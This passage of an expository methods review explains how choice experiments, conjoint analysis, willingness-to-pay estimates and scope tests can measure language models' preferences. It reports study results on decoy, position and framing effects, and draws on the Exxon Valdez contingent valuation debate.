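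The decoy effect may also appear in choices very unlike the textbook examples. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), language models played travellers who chose repeatedly between roads. The researchers calibrated a standard traffic model to the travellers' choices between two roads, then added a third. In one setting, only 2 percent took the new road, while the other two drew 24 and 74 percent. Compared with the standard model's prediction, the share had shifted towards the road that was better than the new one in every respect. The same happened in a second setting. In a third, the new road drew 49 percent. Because the travellers' choices also affected congestion, this experiment is weaker evidence about a single choice than a direct comparison of prompts would be.

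Decoys seem less able to change what online shopping agents choose when the products have ratings, because the ratings nearly determine the choice. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave six models sets of three products. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of selection by 74 to 98 percentage points, and being the cheapest raised it by 42 to 57. Being first on the list lowered it by 16 to 37 points, although this effect was not statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4. These results are only indirect evidence about decoys, because the third product was not designed to be worse than one of the others.

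A position effect can easily be mistaken for a decoy effect, because adding an option usually changes the positions of the others. When agents chose between two tools with identical descriptions in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, while Claude favoured the second. Jev is also sensitive to order. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, asked it to choose between a programme that eliminated one risk completely and another that reduced harm more overall. It chose the programme that reduced harm more overall 99.6 percent of the time when that programme came last, but 65.6 percent of the time when it came first.

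Rotating the options through every position removes most of this problem. But a menu of three also differs from a menu of two in its length and its letters. A better comparison uses two menus of three, one with a decoy that is worse only than A and one with a decoy that is worse only than B. Suppose the logit gap in favour of A, averaged over all the orders, is as follows:

| Menu | Gap in favour of A |
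|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| A, B and a decoy worse than A | 0.8 |
| A, B and a decoy worse than B | 0.4 |

A's advantage is 0.8 larger in the second row than in the first, but it also grows by 0.4 when the decoy should help B. If the two decoys are equally strong, attraction accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.8 (half the difference between the last two rows), and the other 0.6 comes from having a third option at all.

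Adding a second decoy, aimed at the other option, provides a further check. *Choice by Rejection* (2021) discusses menus in which this fourth option reverses the effect of the first decoy. In the example, a menu with both decoys should give a gap of about 0.6 if their effects cancel and the fourth option has no other effect.

A similar check on scales like the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted would need far fewer questions than fitting the scale. A researcher could draw 200 sets of three outcomes at random, present each set in all six orders, and compare the model's choices with the shares the fitted scale predicts. For three options, the predictions of Luce's model and Case V usually differ by only a few percentage points, so a much larger gap between the predicted and actual shares would suggest that an outcome's value depends on which others are offered with it. Some sets should contain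 two descriptions of the same outcome, to show whether the model treats them as one option or two.

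## Experiments that vary the attributes of the options

Mazeika and colleagues' scale gives every outcome a single number. That number doesn't show which features of an outcome matter to the model, and it can't be used to predict the value of an outcome outside the list. Discrete choice experiments avoid both problems by varying the options' features, or attributes, independently and estimating how much each contributes to the choice.

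### From whole options to part-worths

In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people value goods for their characteristics. On this view, someone looking for a flat wants space and a short trip to work, and each flat is a bundle of such characteristics. A part-worth is the contribution of one characteristic, such as a third room, to the value of the bundle. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its part-worths, a few part-worths are enough to predict the value of every possible flat.

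Luce and Tukey's conjoint measurement provides a way to check whether they do add up. Suppose someone makes these choices between flats that differ only in rooms and commuting time:

- three rooms and 30 minutes over two rooms and 10 minutes
- two rooms and 50 minutes over one room and 30 minutes

Writing r for the part-worth of the rooms and m for that of the minutes, the choices imply

r(3) + m(30) > r(2) + m(10)

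r(2) + m(50) > r(1) + m(30).

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves r(3) + m(50) > r(1) + m(10). So no set of part-worths can reproduce the person's choices unless they also prefer three rooms and 50 minutes to one room and 10 minutes. This requirement is the cancellation condition, and a researcher can test it without assuming anything about the size of the part-worths.

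The condition can fail for good reasons. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) point out in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* that a guest rating of 4.7 is more credible when it comes from thousands of reviews than from a handful. The value of the rating then depends on the number of reviews, so the researcher has to add a term for the combination.

Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought conjoint measurement into marketing in 1971. Consumers ranked or rated descriptions of products, and the researcher calculated part-worths from the answers. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth instead had respondents choose from small sets of options, and analysed the choices with McFadden's multinomial logit. The logit's random term can absorb both an occasional inconsistent answer and a systematic failure of the cancellation condition, so the software will report part-worths even when an option's value isn't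 the sum of its part-worths.

### Building the questions

The values an attribute can take are called its levels. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between hotel rooms described by seven attributes, taken from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The view, access to the hotel's club, free minibar contents, guest smartphone and cancellation terms each had two levels. The floor had three levels and the price had five, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. That makes 480 different rooms (2⁵ × 3 × 5) and 114,960 possible pairs.

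Reusens and colleagues shuffled the 480 rooms into 240 pairs, so that every room appeared once. The design is balanced, with each price appearing 96 times and half of the rooms at each price overlooking the harbour. If all the harbour rooms had been expensive, nobody could have distinguished a preference for views from a preference for high prices. Even a partial overlap makes the estimates less precise. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two attributes makes the variance of their estimated weights about five times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

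People tire of answering questions, so survey researchers choose their pairs carefully. A common yardstick is D-efficiency. For K weights, a design's D-error is

D-error = det(Σ)^(1/K),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, which records how uncertain they are and how their errors go together. The most efficient design has the smallest D-error. In a choice model, however, Σ depends on the weights themselves, so the researcher has to guess them in advance. The information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the two options. A pair that splits 95 to 5 therefore provides only about a fifth as much information as one that splits evenly.

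If these hotel rooms were paired at random, one room would be at least as good as the other on every attribute in about 45 of 240 pairs, counting a higher floor as better. A researcher learns almost nothing about trade-offs from such pairs. They matter less with a language model, since a researcher can cheaply ask it thousands of questions. But a design that works well for people may not suit a model, because a pair that splits people's choices 70 to 30 could split a decisive model's choices 99 to 1.

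### The average effect of an attribute

Most researchers used to analyse these experiments by assuming a formula for how people choose, such as the logit. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) showed that varying the attributes at random allows a simpler analysis. In one of the paper's experiments, 311 Americans each chose one candidate from each of six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. Eight attributes, including religion, income and age, varied at random. These attributes could be combined into 186,624 candidates, and the respondents saw fewer than 4,000 of them.

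Hainmueller and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each attribute instead of the value of each candidate. To define the effect of being rich, take a rich candidate and an opponent and find the probability that respondents choose the rich one. Then make the candidate poor, change nothing else, and find the probability again. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the difference between these two probabilities, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes:

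AMCE = average of [ P(chosen if rich) − P(chosen if poor) ].

Because wealth is assigned at random, rich and poor candidates are alike on average in every other respect, even though no respondent sees both versions of a candidate in otherwise identical circumstances. If the researcher draws each attribute independently of the others, the share of rich candidates that respondents chose minus the share of poor candidates they chose is an unbiased estimate of the average marginal component effect (AMCE).

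The estimate assumes that earlier questions don't affect later answers, which a researcher can guarantee for a language model by starting a new session for each question. It also assumes that the order of the profiles doesn't affect the choice, but for many language models it does.

Baig and colleagues used this method to audit twelve models. Each model repeatedly chose one hotel out of five to recommend, so a hotel's chance of being recommended was 20 percent on average.

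| Change in the hotel's description | Effect on chance of recommendation |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 points |
| High price | −30.0 points |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 points |
| More reviews | +8.3 points |
| Member of a chain | −1.8 points |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 points |

They also asked the models for their reasons. The attributes a model mentioned imperfectly matched the ones that affected its choices, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. A hotel's position on the list affected the models' choices, but they didn't mention it, and they cited the brand more often than its small effect warranted. An experiment can therefore reveal influences that a researcher would miss by only asking the model for its reasons.

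Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, objected that political scientists often misread the AMCE as the preference of the majority. It actually mixes the direction of preferences with their intensity. Imagine that 60 percent of voters choose by party and prefer a woman when the parties are the same. The other 40 percent always prefer a man and consider party only to break a tie. Against random opponents from two equally common parties, being a woman raises a candidate's chances by 25 points among the party voters and lowers them by 50 points among the others. The AMCE is

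0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5 points,

even though most voters would choose the woman from two otherwise identical candidates. Defenders of the AMCE reply that election researchers usually want to know the effect on a candidate's share of the vote, and in this example that effect is indeed −5 points.

A study of a single model avoids the problem of averaging over voters, but averaging over several models can mislead in the same way. On average across the twelve models in Baig's study, being listed first was worth about as much as a price cut of $12 a night, but in one model the advantage was roughly ten times as large.

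### Turning weights into money

An AMCE also depends on how noisy the choices are, whereas willingness to pay does not. Suppose a fitted logit gives a view a weight of 0.6 and each dollar of price a weight of −0.02. The respondent's willingness to pay for the view, meaning the most they would pay for it, is then 0.6/0.02 = $30. Another respondent with the same tastes and half the noise has weights of 1.2 and −0.04, which also give $30 because the scale parameter cancels in the ratio.

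The choice probabilities do change. If two rooms cost the same, the noisier respondent picks the one with the view 65 percent of the time, and the steadier respondent picks it 77 percent of the time. These two respondents would have different AMCEs despite their identical tastes, although Baig and colleagues describe AMCEs as comparable across models and temperatures. A price equivalent, such as the $12 for first place, is safer to compare.

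In Reusens's fits for the hotel rooms, Gemini 3.1 Pro's weight on club access was five times as large as Llama 3.3 70B's. But its weight on price was eleven times as large, so its willingness to pay for club access was less than half of Llama's. The table gives each feature's value in Hong Kong dollars a night.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
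| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued club access and free cancellation more than the guests did, and valued the view less. Llama's figure for club access is partly an extrapolation, because no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600.

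Dividing by the price weight can give implausibly large amounts when that weight is close to zero. When the prompt added that the user's company was paying for everything, the fit implied that Gemini would pay HK$92,562 a night for club access. No room cost more than HK$3,200, so the figure suggests that price barely affected Gemini's choices. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini's choices depended only on price, and Reusens and colleagues could not fit the logit. This is because the estimated weights grow without limit when a respondent follows a rule perfectly, as Thurstone's distances do for unanimous pairs.

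Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but left them out of the main results. The attributes explained little of these models' choices. The models often chose the first option whatever its attributes, and some fits implied a preference for higher prices. The orderly values in the table therefore come from models that the researchers selected partly because their values made sense.

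Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, used a simpler design with two attributes, an inconvenience and a payment. Six models acted as a user's assistant and accepted or declined offers of €0.10 to €1,000, such as a refund for waiting another hour. The paper defined the price of an inconvenience as the payment at which a model would accept the offer half the time. Here are the prices for four of the models, in euros.

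| | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Electric shock at half of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | under 0.10 | over 1,000 |

Translating the prompt into Chinese also raised Llama's price for an hour's wait from €0.96 to more than €1,000, but hardly changed GPT-4o's. The fitted curves give many of these prices margins of error of a few percent, but those margins apply only to one prompt in one language.

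### Checks on the respondent

Survey researchers usually include questions to check whether respondents are considering the options properly. The simplest offers a dominated option, one that is worse than another option in some respect and better in none. Buchanan and Foster's twelve models passed this test with investment portfolios. The models Cedro and colleagues tested did not always pass. Some declined €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and every model rejected or undervalued free money in at least one of the four scenarios. When asked why, the models often replied that the offer was suspicious. If that explanation is right, they failed because they assumed a catch that the prompt didn't mention, rather than through carelessness.

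Another check is to repeat a question. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, had people and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose between pairs of life stories. When people saw the same pair four weeks later, they chose the same story 74 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 did so about 92 percent of the time when asked again in a new session. But an exact repeat keeps the stories in the same order, so it can't detect the effect of order, which was about five times as strong on GPT-5.4's choices as on people's, and in the opposite direction.

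Many surveys let respondents choose neither option, because shoppers can leave without buying anything. Without this opt-out, a researcher learns which of two rooms respondents prefer but not whether they would book either. Because Cedro's models could always decline, the experiment showed that Mixtral refused to accept a shock at any price, which a forced choice between two shocks would have hidden.

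Researchers also test whether respondents ignore an attribute. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 either 1,000 tokens in a month or a larger number later. The size of the later reward made no difference. When it came three years after the smaller one, GPT-3.5 was no more likely to choose 27,000 tokens than 1,157. But when both rewards came at the same time, the amounts affected its choice. GPT-3.5 chose by time first and used the amount only to break ties. An attribute can therefore have a weight of zero because another attribute always decides the choice first. Researchers can check for this by including pairs that differ only in the attribute that seems to have no effect.

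### Predicting people or measuring the model

Some researchers use language models in these experiments to predict people's choices. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), for example, proposes surveying about 10 percent of the usual number of participants and simulating the rest. Others want to know what the model itself tends to choose, for instance because travellers let it pick their hotels. A model's agreement with people's answers is evidence of success only when the aim is to predict people's choices.

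Abdel Haq and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4 could predict which lives people would prefer. They started from 28 life stories and randomly varied the income, age at death, era of birth, hardship at work and health of the person in each story. A sample of 2,907 Americans made 29,748 choices about which life they would prefer for themselves, and GPT-5.4 answered the same questions. The survey's results were still unpublished, so GPT-5.4 could not have learned them in training.

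The top half of the table shows how strongly GPT-5.4 responded to three attributes, as a multiple of people's response. The bottom half shows the values obtained by dividing by the response to income, also as multiples of people's.

| | Answering directly | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Response to income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to length of life | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Response to hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
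| Value of length of life, in income | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Value of avoiding hardship, in income | 0.69 | 1.75 |

The division again removes differences in noise. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its values were within 50 percent of people's, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reasoning made it slightly better at predicting individual choices but worse at matching people's values.

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with less encouraging results. It repeated six published political experiments with five models, giving each simulated respondent a real participant's background and questions. The models usually got the direction of an attribute's effect right but often got its size wrong. In many cases the typical error was above 5 percentage points, the median effect size in well-known experiments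 of this kind. None of the models reproduced individual participants' choices well enough to pass the test.

In every experiment, the models reproduced how often each attribute level appeared among the chosen profiles. This is weak evidence because people and models chose from the same profiles, so a model that answered at random would probably have matched those frequencies too.

Even perfect predictions of people's choices would not show what a model values. Abdel Haq and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 to answer as a person would, and a model with no preferences of its own could do that well. A model's values can also differ from people's without being mistaken, as when Gemini valued club access at twice the guests' figure. For this reason, Reusens and colleagues treat the human values only as a reference point.

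An experiment meant to measure the model needs trade-offs that stay the same when irrelevant details change. Swapping the two rooms lowered Llama's value for the harbour view from HK$511 to HK$193 and raised GPT-4o's from HK$116 to HK$365. Their values for the club changed much less. The prompt told the models to decide on behalf of a user, so their values may be guesses about the user's preferences. Llama valued the club at −HK$190 when deciding for the student and HK$9,746 when deciding for the business traveller.

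### When changing one attribute changes several

Random variation makes the attributes in the prompt unrelated to one another, but attributes that the prompt leaves out may still vary with them, because a model may infer the missing attributes from the stated ones. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this by varying the prices of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice the normal level. They asked GPT-4o mini to imagine seeing a product at a given price and to fill in what it had cost last time. The model filled in higher past prices when the current price was higher. Its answers for the price of a competing product and the number of days until expiry also rose with the current price.

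These guesses are sensible, since prices in real shops tend to move together, but an experiment is supposed to change one thing at a time. As the price rose, the share of simulated customers who bought the product first increased and then fell, whereas purchases by about 1,000 real people fell steadily.

People may also suspect that a cheap room is small, but their income and past purchases don't change when a researcher changes a price on the screen. A simulated customer's income and past come only from what the prompt states or implies, so changing the price can change them too. Putting both options in one prompt helps because the model's assumptions about the customer then apply to both, though it may still make different assumptions about each option.

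The effect on willingness to pay can be large. With the earlier weights of 0.6 for a view and −0.02 per dollar, the view is worth $30. If each extra dollar also leads the model to expect a better room, and this adds 0.01, the measured price weight is −0.01 and the view appears to be worth $60. The scale parameter cancels when the view weight is divided by the price weight, but this error does not. If the expected quality added 0.03 per dollar, the measured price weight would be +0.01, and the model would seem to prefer higher prices. Reusens and colleagues found an apparent preference for higher prices when they described a business traveller and added examples of expensive past choices. They suggest that Gemini was equating a higher price with more comfort.

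Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. A hotel manager who wants to know how a higher listed price would change recommendations should include the model's inferences, since they would affect real recommendations too. But a researcher who wants to know how the model weighs money against a view should exclude them.

Inference may also explain part of the effect of mentioning the club's benefits. When Reusens and colleagues removed breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club, Llama's value for access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They attribute the change to the length and appeal of the description, but a club with unspecified benefits may also be worth less than one that serves breakfast. Adding words that describe no further benefit would separate the two explanations.

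One remedy is to state the missing attributes, but this can make them too prominent. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise. Real shoppers are less attentive to price. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model that the price was drawn at random. A prompt that did this improved the predictions of every model they tested, and GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. However, the prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' choices, so the information about the random draw may not account for all of the improvement. The new role also makes the prompt less suitable for measuring the model's own choices.

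Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank questions would work as a check in other experiments. In a separate session, a researcher could show the model one of the hotel rooms and ask it to guess the room's size or the hotel's star rating. If the guesses rise with the price, the price weight also reflects what the model infers about the room or hotel from its price. The check would also suit questions about saving lives in different countries, where the model may infer people's age or health from the name of the country.

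## Whether stated values respond to quantity

People who value a good should usually be willing to pay more for a larger amount of it. Economists began to insist on checking this in the 1990s, after an oil spill raised the legal question of whether surveys can measure what nature is worth to people. The check is also useful for language models, since a model may rank outcomes sensibly and still respond very little to the quantities in the prompt.

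### The Exxon Valdez and the bird study

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a good that has no market, such as the protection of wildlife. Some versions let respondents name a sum. Others state a price and ask whether respondents would pay it, often as a vote on a public programme. The method can measure passive-use value, the value people place on something they never visit or use, such as a remote coast. People do not have to buy anything to value a clean coast, so their purchases provide hardly any evidence of this value.

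In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, which killed as many as 250,000 birds. That year, a US appeals court ruled that claims for damage to nature could include passive-use value if it could be measured reliably. The US had about 100 million households, so an average loss of only $30 per household would total $3 billion. Alaska used contingent valuation to estimate the damage, while Exxon paid for research into whether the method worked.

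*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports one of the experiments Exxon funded. The researchers asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta how much they would pay for a programme to cover ponds of waste oil, where migrating waterfowl land and die. Each questionnaire gave one of three figures for the number of birds the covers would save each year.

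| Birds saved each year | Average payment | Median payment | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

These figures leave out 29 percent of the answers, mostly because they contained no number, rejected the question in protest or named an implausibly large sum.

If every American household paid the average stated amount, the 2,000 birds would be worth $4 million each and the 200,000 birds $44,000 each. A court valuing dead birds would get values per bird about ninety times apart, depending on which questionnaire it used.

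The averages are imprecise because some people offered nothing and others offered $1,000 or more. The $8 difference between the smallest and largest programmes has a standard error of about $15, so the true difference could be nearly $40. Even then, people would be paying only about 50% more for a hundred times as many birds.

### The scope test and its critics

When the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, it asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether contingent valuation was reliable enough. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) concluded that a careful survey could be the starting point for a court's assessment. But the panel would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult",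 and it put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. Economists call a check for this responsiveness a scope test.

The panel wanted the check because nothing outside the survey can confirm a passive-use value, so the answers should at least be consistent with one another. The panel also took seriously the possibility that people state a sum for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which needn't depend on the number of birds.

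Carson, Flores and Meade defended the method in *Contingent Valuation* (2000). Richard Carson had led Alaska's valuation of the spill, so both sides of this dispute had worked for a party to the case. The paper cites his 1997 review of surveys in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good. Stated values differed significantly with the amount in 31 of these studies, but not in four.

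They blame most failures on poor surveys. The bird study used a short questionnaire that people filled in themselves at a mall, whereas Carson and his co-authors favour long interviews with maps and photographs. The wording may also have made the programmes seem much the same. As Arrow and colleagues noted, the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%".

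Respondents may also doubt that a government can deliver a large programme. Someone who would pay $50 for a small programme and $100 for a large one if both were certain to work might offer $50 for either if they thought the large one had only an even chance of working. In other cases the statistical test was too weak to detect an effect of quantity. One study of wilderness areas of different sizes found no significant effect of size (p = 0.42), but Carson and colleagues report that a regression on the number of acres found one in the same data (p = 0.01).

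A weak response to quantity can also be reasonable. Someone who cares only about the survival of a species may see little benefit in saving more birds once the species is safe. The defenders conceded one persistent problem, that people respond poorly to differences between very small health risks.

### How large a response is large enough?

A significant difference shows only that the response to quantity isn't zero, and a survey with enough respondents can detect a trivial response. In the better-fitting of Desvousges and colleagues' two statistical models, the average payment was $59 for 2,000 birds and $71 for 200,000. They calculated that this difference would have been significant with about 1,000 respondents per version. The study would then have passed the scope test, even though people offered only 20 percent more for a hundred times as many birds.

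The size of the response is easier to judge when it is expressed as an exponent ρ:

value = c × (quantity)^ρ.

If the exponent ρ is 1, ten times the quantity is worth ten times as much. If ρ is 0.5, it is worth about 3.2 times as much, and if ρ is 0, the quantity makes no difference. The averages of $80 and $88 give a ρ of about 0.02.

The value of each additional bird would have to fall extremely steeply to explain this. The average respondent offered 4 cents per bird for the first 2,000 birds. The other 198,000 added $8 in total, or 0.004 cents per bird, about a thousandth as much. Arrow and colleagues accepted that the value of further birds should fall, but they found it hard to see how it could fall almost to nothing when people offered a substantial sum for the first 2,000.

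Economic theory doesn't set a minimum for how steeply stated values must rise with quantity, so a critic and a defender can disagree about whether the same modest increase is adequate. Adding-up tests, which compare the value of a whole with the values of its parts, set a more exact standard.

### Seeing one amount or several

The bird study was an external scope test, in which different people value different amounts. In an internal test, the same people value several amounts, and they almost always offer more money for larger ones. Critics say these respondents may only be trying to look consistent, since someone who has just offered $80 for 2,000 birds can see that 200,000 ought to be worth more. The NOAA panel rejected internal tests for a similar reason.

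External tests avoid this problem but are much noisier, because people differ widely in what they would pay. They may also be too strict. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, argued in a foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues that shoppers can usually see the alternatives side by side. Discrete choice experiments, which he says became more popular partly because of such results, also show each respondent several levels of an attribute.

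Psychologists have studied the same contrast as joint and separate evaluation. In a 1996 experiment by Christopher Hsee, one second-hand music dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second, while people who saw both offered $19 and $27. Anyone can tell a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary. Likewise, few shoppers in Atlanta would have known whether 2,000 birds is a lot.

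In this account, people who see only one amount may care about quantity but be unable to judge it. The exponent of 0.02 would then reflect how hard the question is as well as how much people value the birds.

### Seven steps from worse to better

Ajayi and colleagues ran a kind of scope test on language models. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of outcomes from Mazeika's list, making a seven-step ladder for each. The versions differed in quality or severity, not in number. The instructions gave a change from a poor generator to an excellent one as an example to follow, and a change from one generator to five as an example to avoid. The ladders therefore left out outcomes that differ only in amount, including seventeen sums of money from $1 to $100 million. Economists also apply scope tests to quality, but the results from these ladders may not carry over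 to quantity.

Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the ladders, and 100 remained. The researchers then tested 16 model configurations in two ways. In direct comparisons, a model chose between two steps of the same ladder. In the other test, it compared each step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, answering twenty times per pair. For each outside statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, which should never fall as the outcome improves.

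The models chose the better step in 97.3 percent of the direct comparisons, and 59.5 percent of the curves never fell. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts single answers and the second counts whole curves, which fail if they contain even one reversal. The results also include a stricter count of the direct comparisons, which requires the models to get every pair of steps in a ladder right, in both orders. They did so for only 54 percent of the ladders, which is no better than they did against outside statements.

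The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Ladders with every direct comparison right | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 72% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning | 79% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 70% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, no reasoning | 24% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
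| GLM-4.5 base | – | 10.1% | 87.4% |

GPT-5.4 without reasoning does show the gap the headline figures suggest. It ordered most ladders perfectly but often reversed the order when the alternative was a statement from outside the ladder.

Random sampling should cause few of the reversals, because Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of 0. Independent draws could cause many more. If a model's true win rates rose from 20 to 80 percent in steps of 10 points, with twenty independent draws per step, fewer than a quarter of the observed curves would rise without a reversal. Even at a temperature of 0, small variations in how a server runs the model can change an answer when the two logit scores are almost equal, and one changed answer in twenty can be enough to make a curve fail. The paper defines a resampling check that would help to separate noise from real reversals, but it doesn't report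 the results.

The measure is too strict about small dips and too lenient about flat curves. A model that prefers an outside statement to all seven steps produces a row of zeros, which passes because it never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest share of curves that never fall and the lowest share with a significant rise. At least 22 percent of its curves must have passed despite being flat or nearly flat, and those curves would fail by the standard of the bird study.

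But a flat curve doesn't always mean that the model is insensitive. If the outside statement describes a catastrophe, even the worst version of a minor inconvenience will win every time, so the comparisons give no information about the steps. Flat curves could also explain part of the difference between topics, which Ajayi and colleagues attribute to disagreement in the training text. Among reasoning models, 89 percent of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43 percent for religion, a figure that comes from a single ladder.

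The share of curves that never fall is only 10.1 percent for GLM-4.5 base, a model that was not further trained to be an assistant. This is probably because the researchers scored it using the probabilities of the answer tokens instead of counting answers. If they did not round these probabilities, ties would be very rare, and a drop from 51.2 to 51.1 percent would count as a reversal. The model's other results support this explanation, because 87.4 percent of its curves rose significantly, and a curve that never changes direction fitted them very closely. Without this model, the average share of curves that never fall is 62.8 percent.

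Some of the incoherence is probably real, especially for GPT-5.4. It doesn't necessarily disappear in larger models, since GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full model both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but it lowered the share for another version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

### Sums of money rated alone and together

Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate, on a scale from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They fitted the ratings with the same kind of formula as above, so the results can be compared with those of the bird study.

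| What the respondent saw | Exponent | Effect of ten times the amount |
|---|---|---|
| People: one number of birds | 0.02 | × 1.05 |
| Nine models: one sum per prompt | 0.01 to 0.37 | × 1.02 to 2.3 |
| Two models: one sum, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | × 2.2 to 3.6 |
| Two models: all sums in one prompt | 0.87 to 0.98 | × 7.4 to 9.5 |

Some of the models barely responded to the amount when they saw one sum at a time, but ratings were nearly proportional to the money when the models saw all the sums together. Only OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 saw the amounts together, but both showed the same pattern when the amounts were percentage changes in a share price.

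Showing a model all the sums at once also meant asking for a list of numbers, which could by itself lead the model to spread its ratings out. The exponents also rose when the model gave one rating per prompt with its earlier ratings in view, which helps to rule out the list format as the whole explanation.

The ratings may be flat because a model shown only "£2" wasn't told that the largest sum in the experiment was £12. Like Hsee's subjects who saw a single dictionary, it had nothing to compare the number with. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £2 or less an average of 76 percent of the maximum rating, which left little room to rate larger gains higher.

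But the nearly proportional ratings aren't necessarily a better measure of value. A model given the whole list can divide each sum by the largest and multiply by 50. This would produce an exponent of 1 even if the ratings reflected no judgment about how winning money feels. Critics raised the same objection to internal scope tests, and it may be stronger here because language models do such arithmetic easily.

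Comparing sums changed the exponent and, for some models, the relative weight of gains and losses. When rating each sum separately, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people's choices usually give losses more weight. With all the sums in one prompt, the difference disappeared for gpt-5-nano and reversed for Kimi. A researcher who used only separate ratings would have missed that the preference depends on the format of the question.

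The models also used amounts well when choosing. Five of the nine took a gamble at least 94 percent of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount. A choice always shows a model at least two amounts, so a model can do well in paired comparisons even if its ratings of single outcomes barely change with the amount.

### A scope test for language models

Survey researchers can ask the same people about several amounts (an internal test) or ask different people about each amount (an external test). Earlier answers can influence later ones in an internal test, and differences between people make an external test less precise. With a language model, a researcher can avoid both problems by asking the same model about each amount in a separate session.

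Ratings are a poor choice for this test because they have a maximum. A better design has the model choose between the good and a sum of money, and varies the sum until the model picks each option equally often, averaged over both orders of presentation. Suppose that sum is $50,000 for saving 2,000 birds. If it is $60,000 for saving 200,000, the exponent is 0.04, about as low as in the bird study. If it is $1 million, the exponent is 0.65. This design also avoids taking ratios of fitted values on a scale whose zero is arbitrary.

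The design works only if the model's choices depend on how much money is offered. To test this, the researcher could pair different sums with the same fixed alternative and present each pair in a separate session. The seventeen sums that Ajayi and colleagues left out could be used here. The researcher should also include harms, for which a larger number is worse, because otherwise a model could pass by always favouring the larger number.

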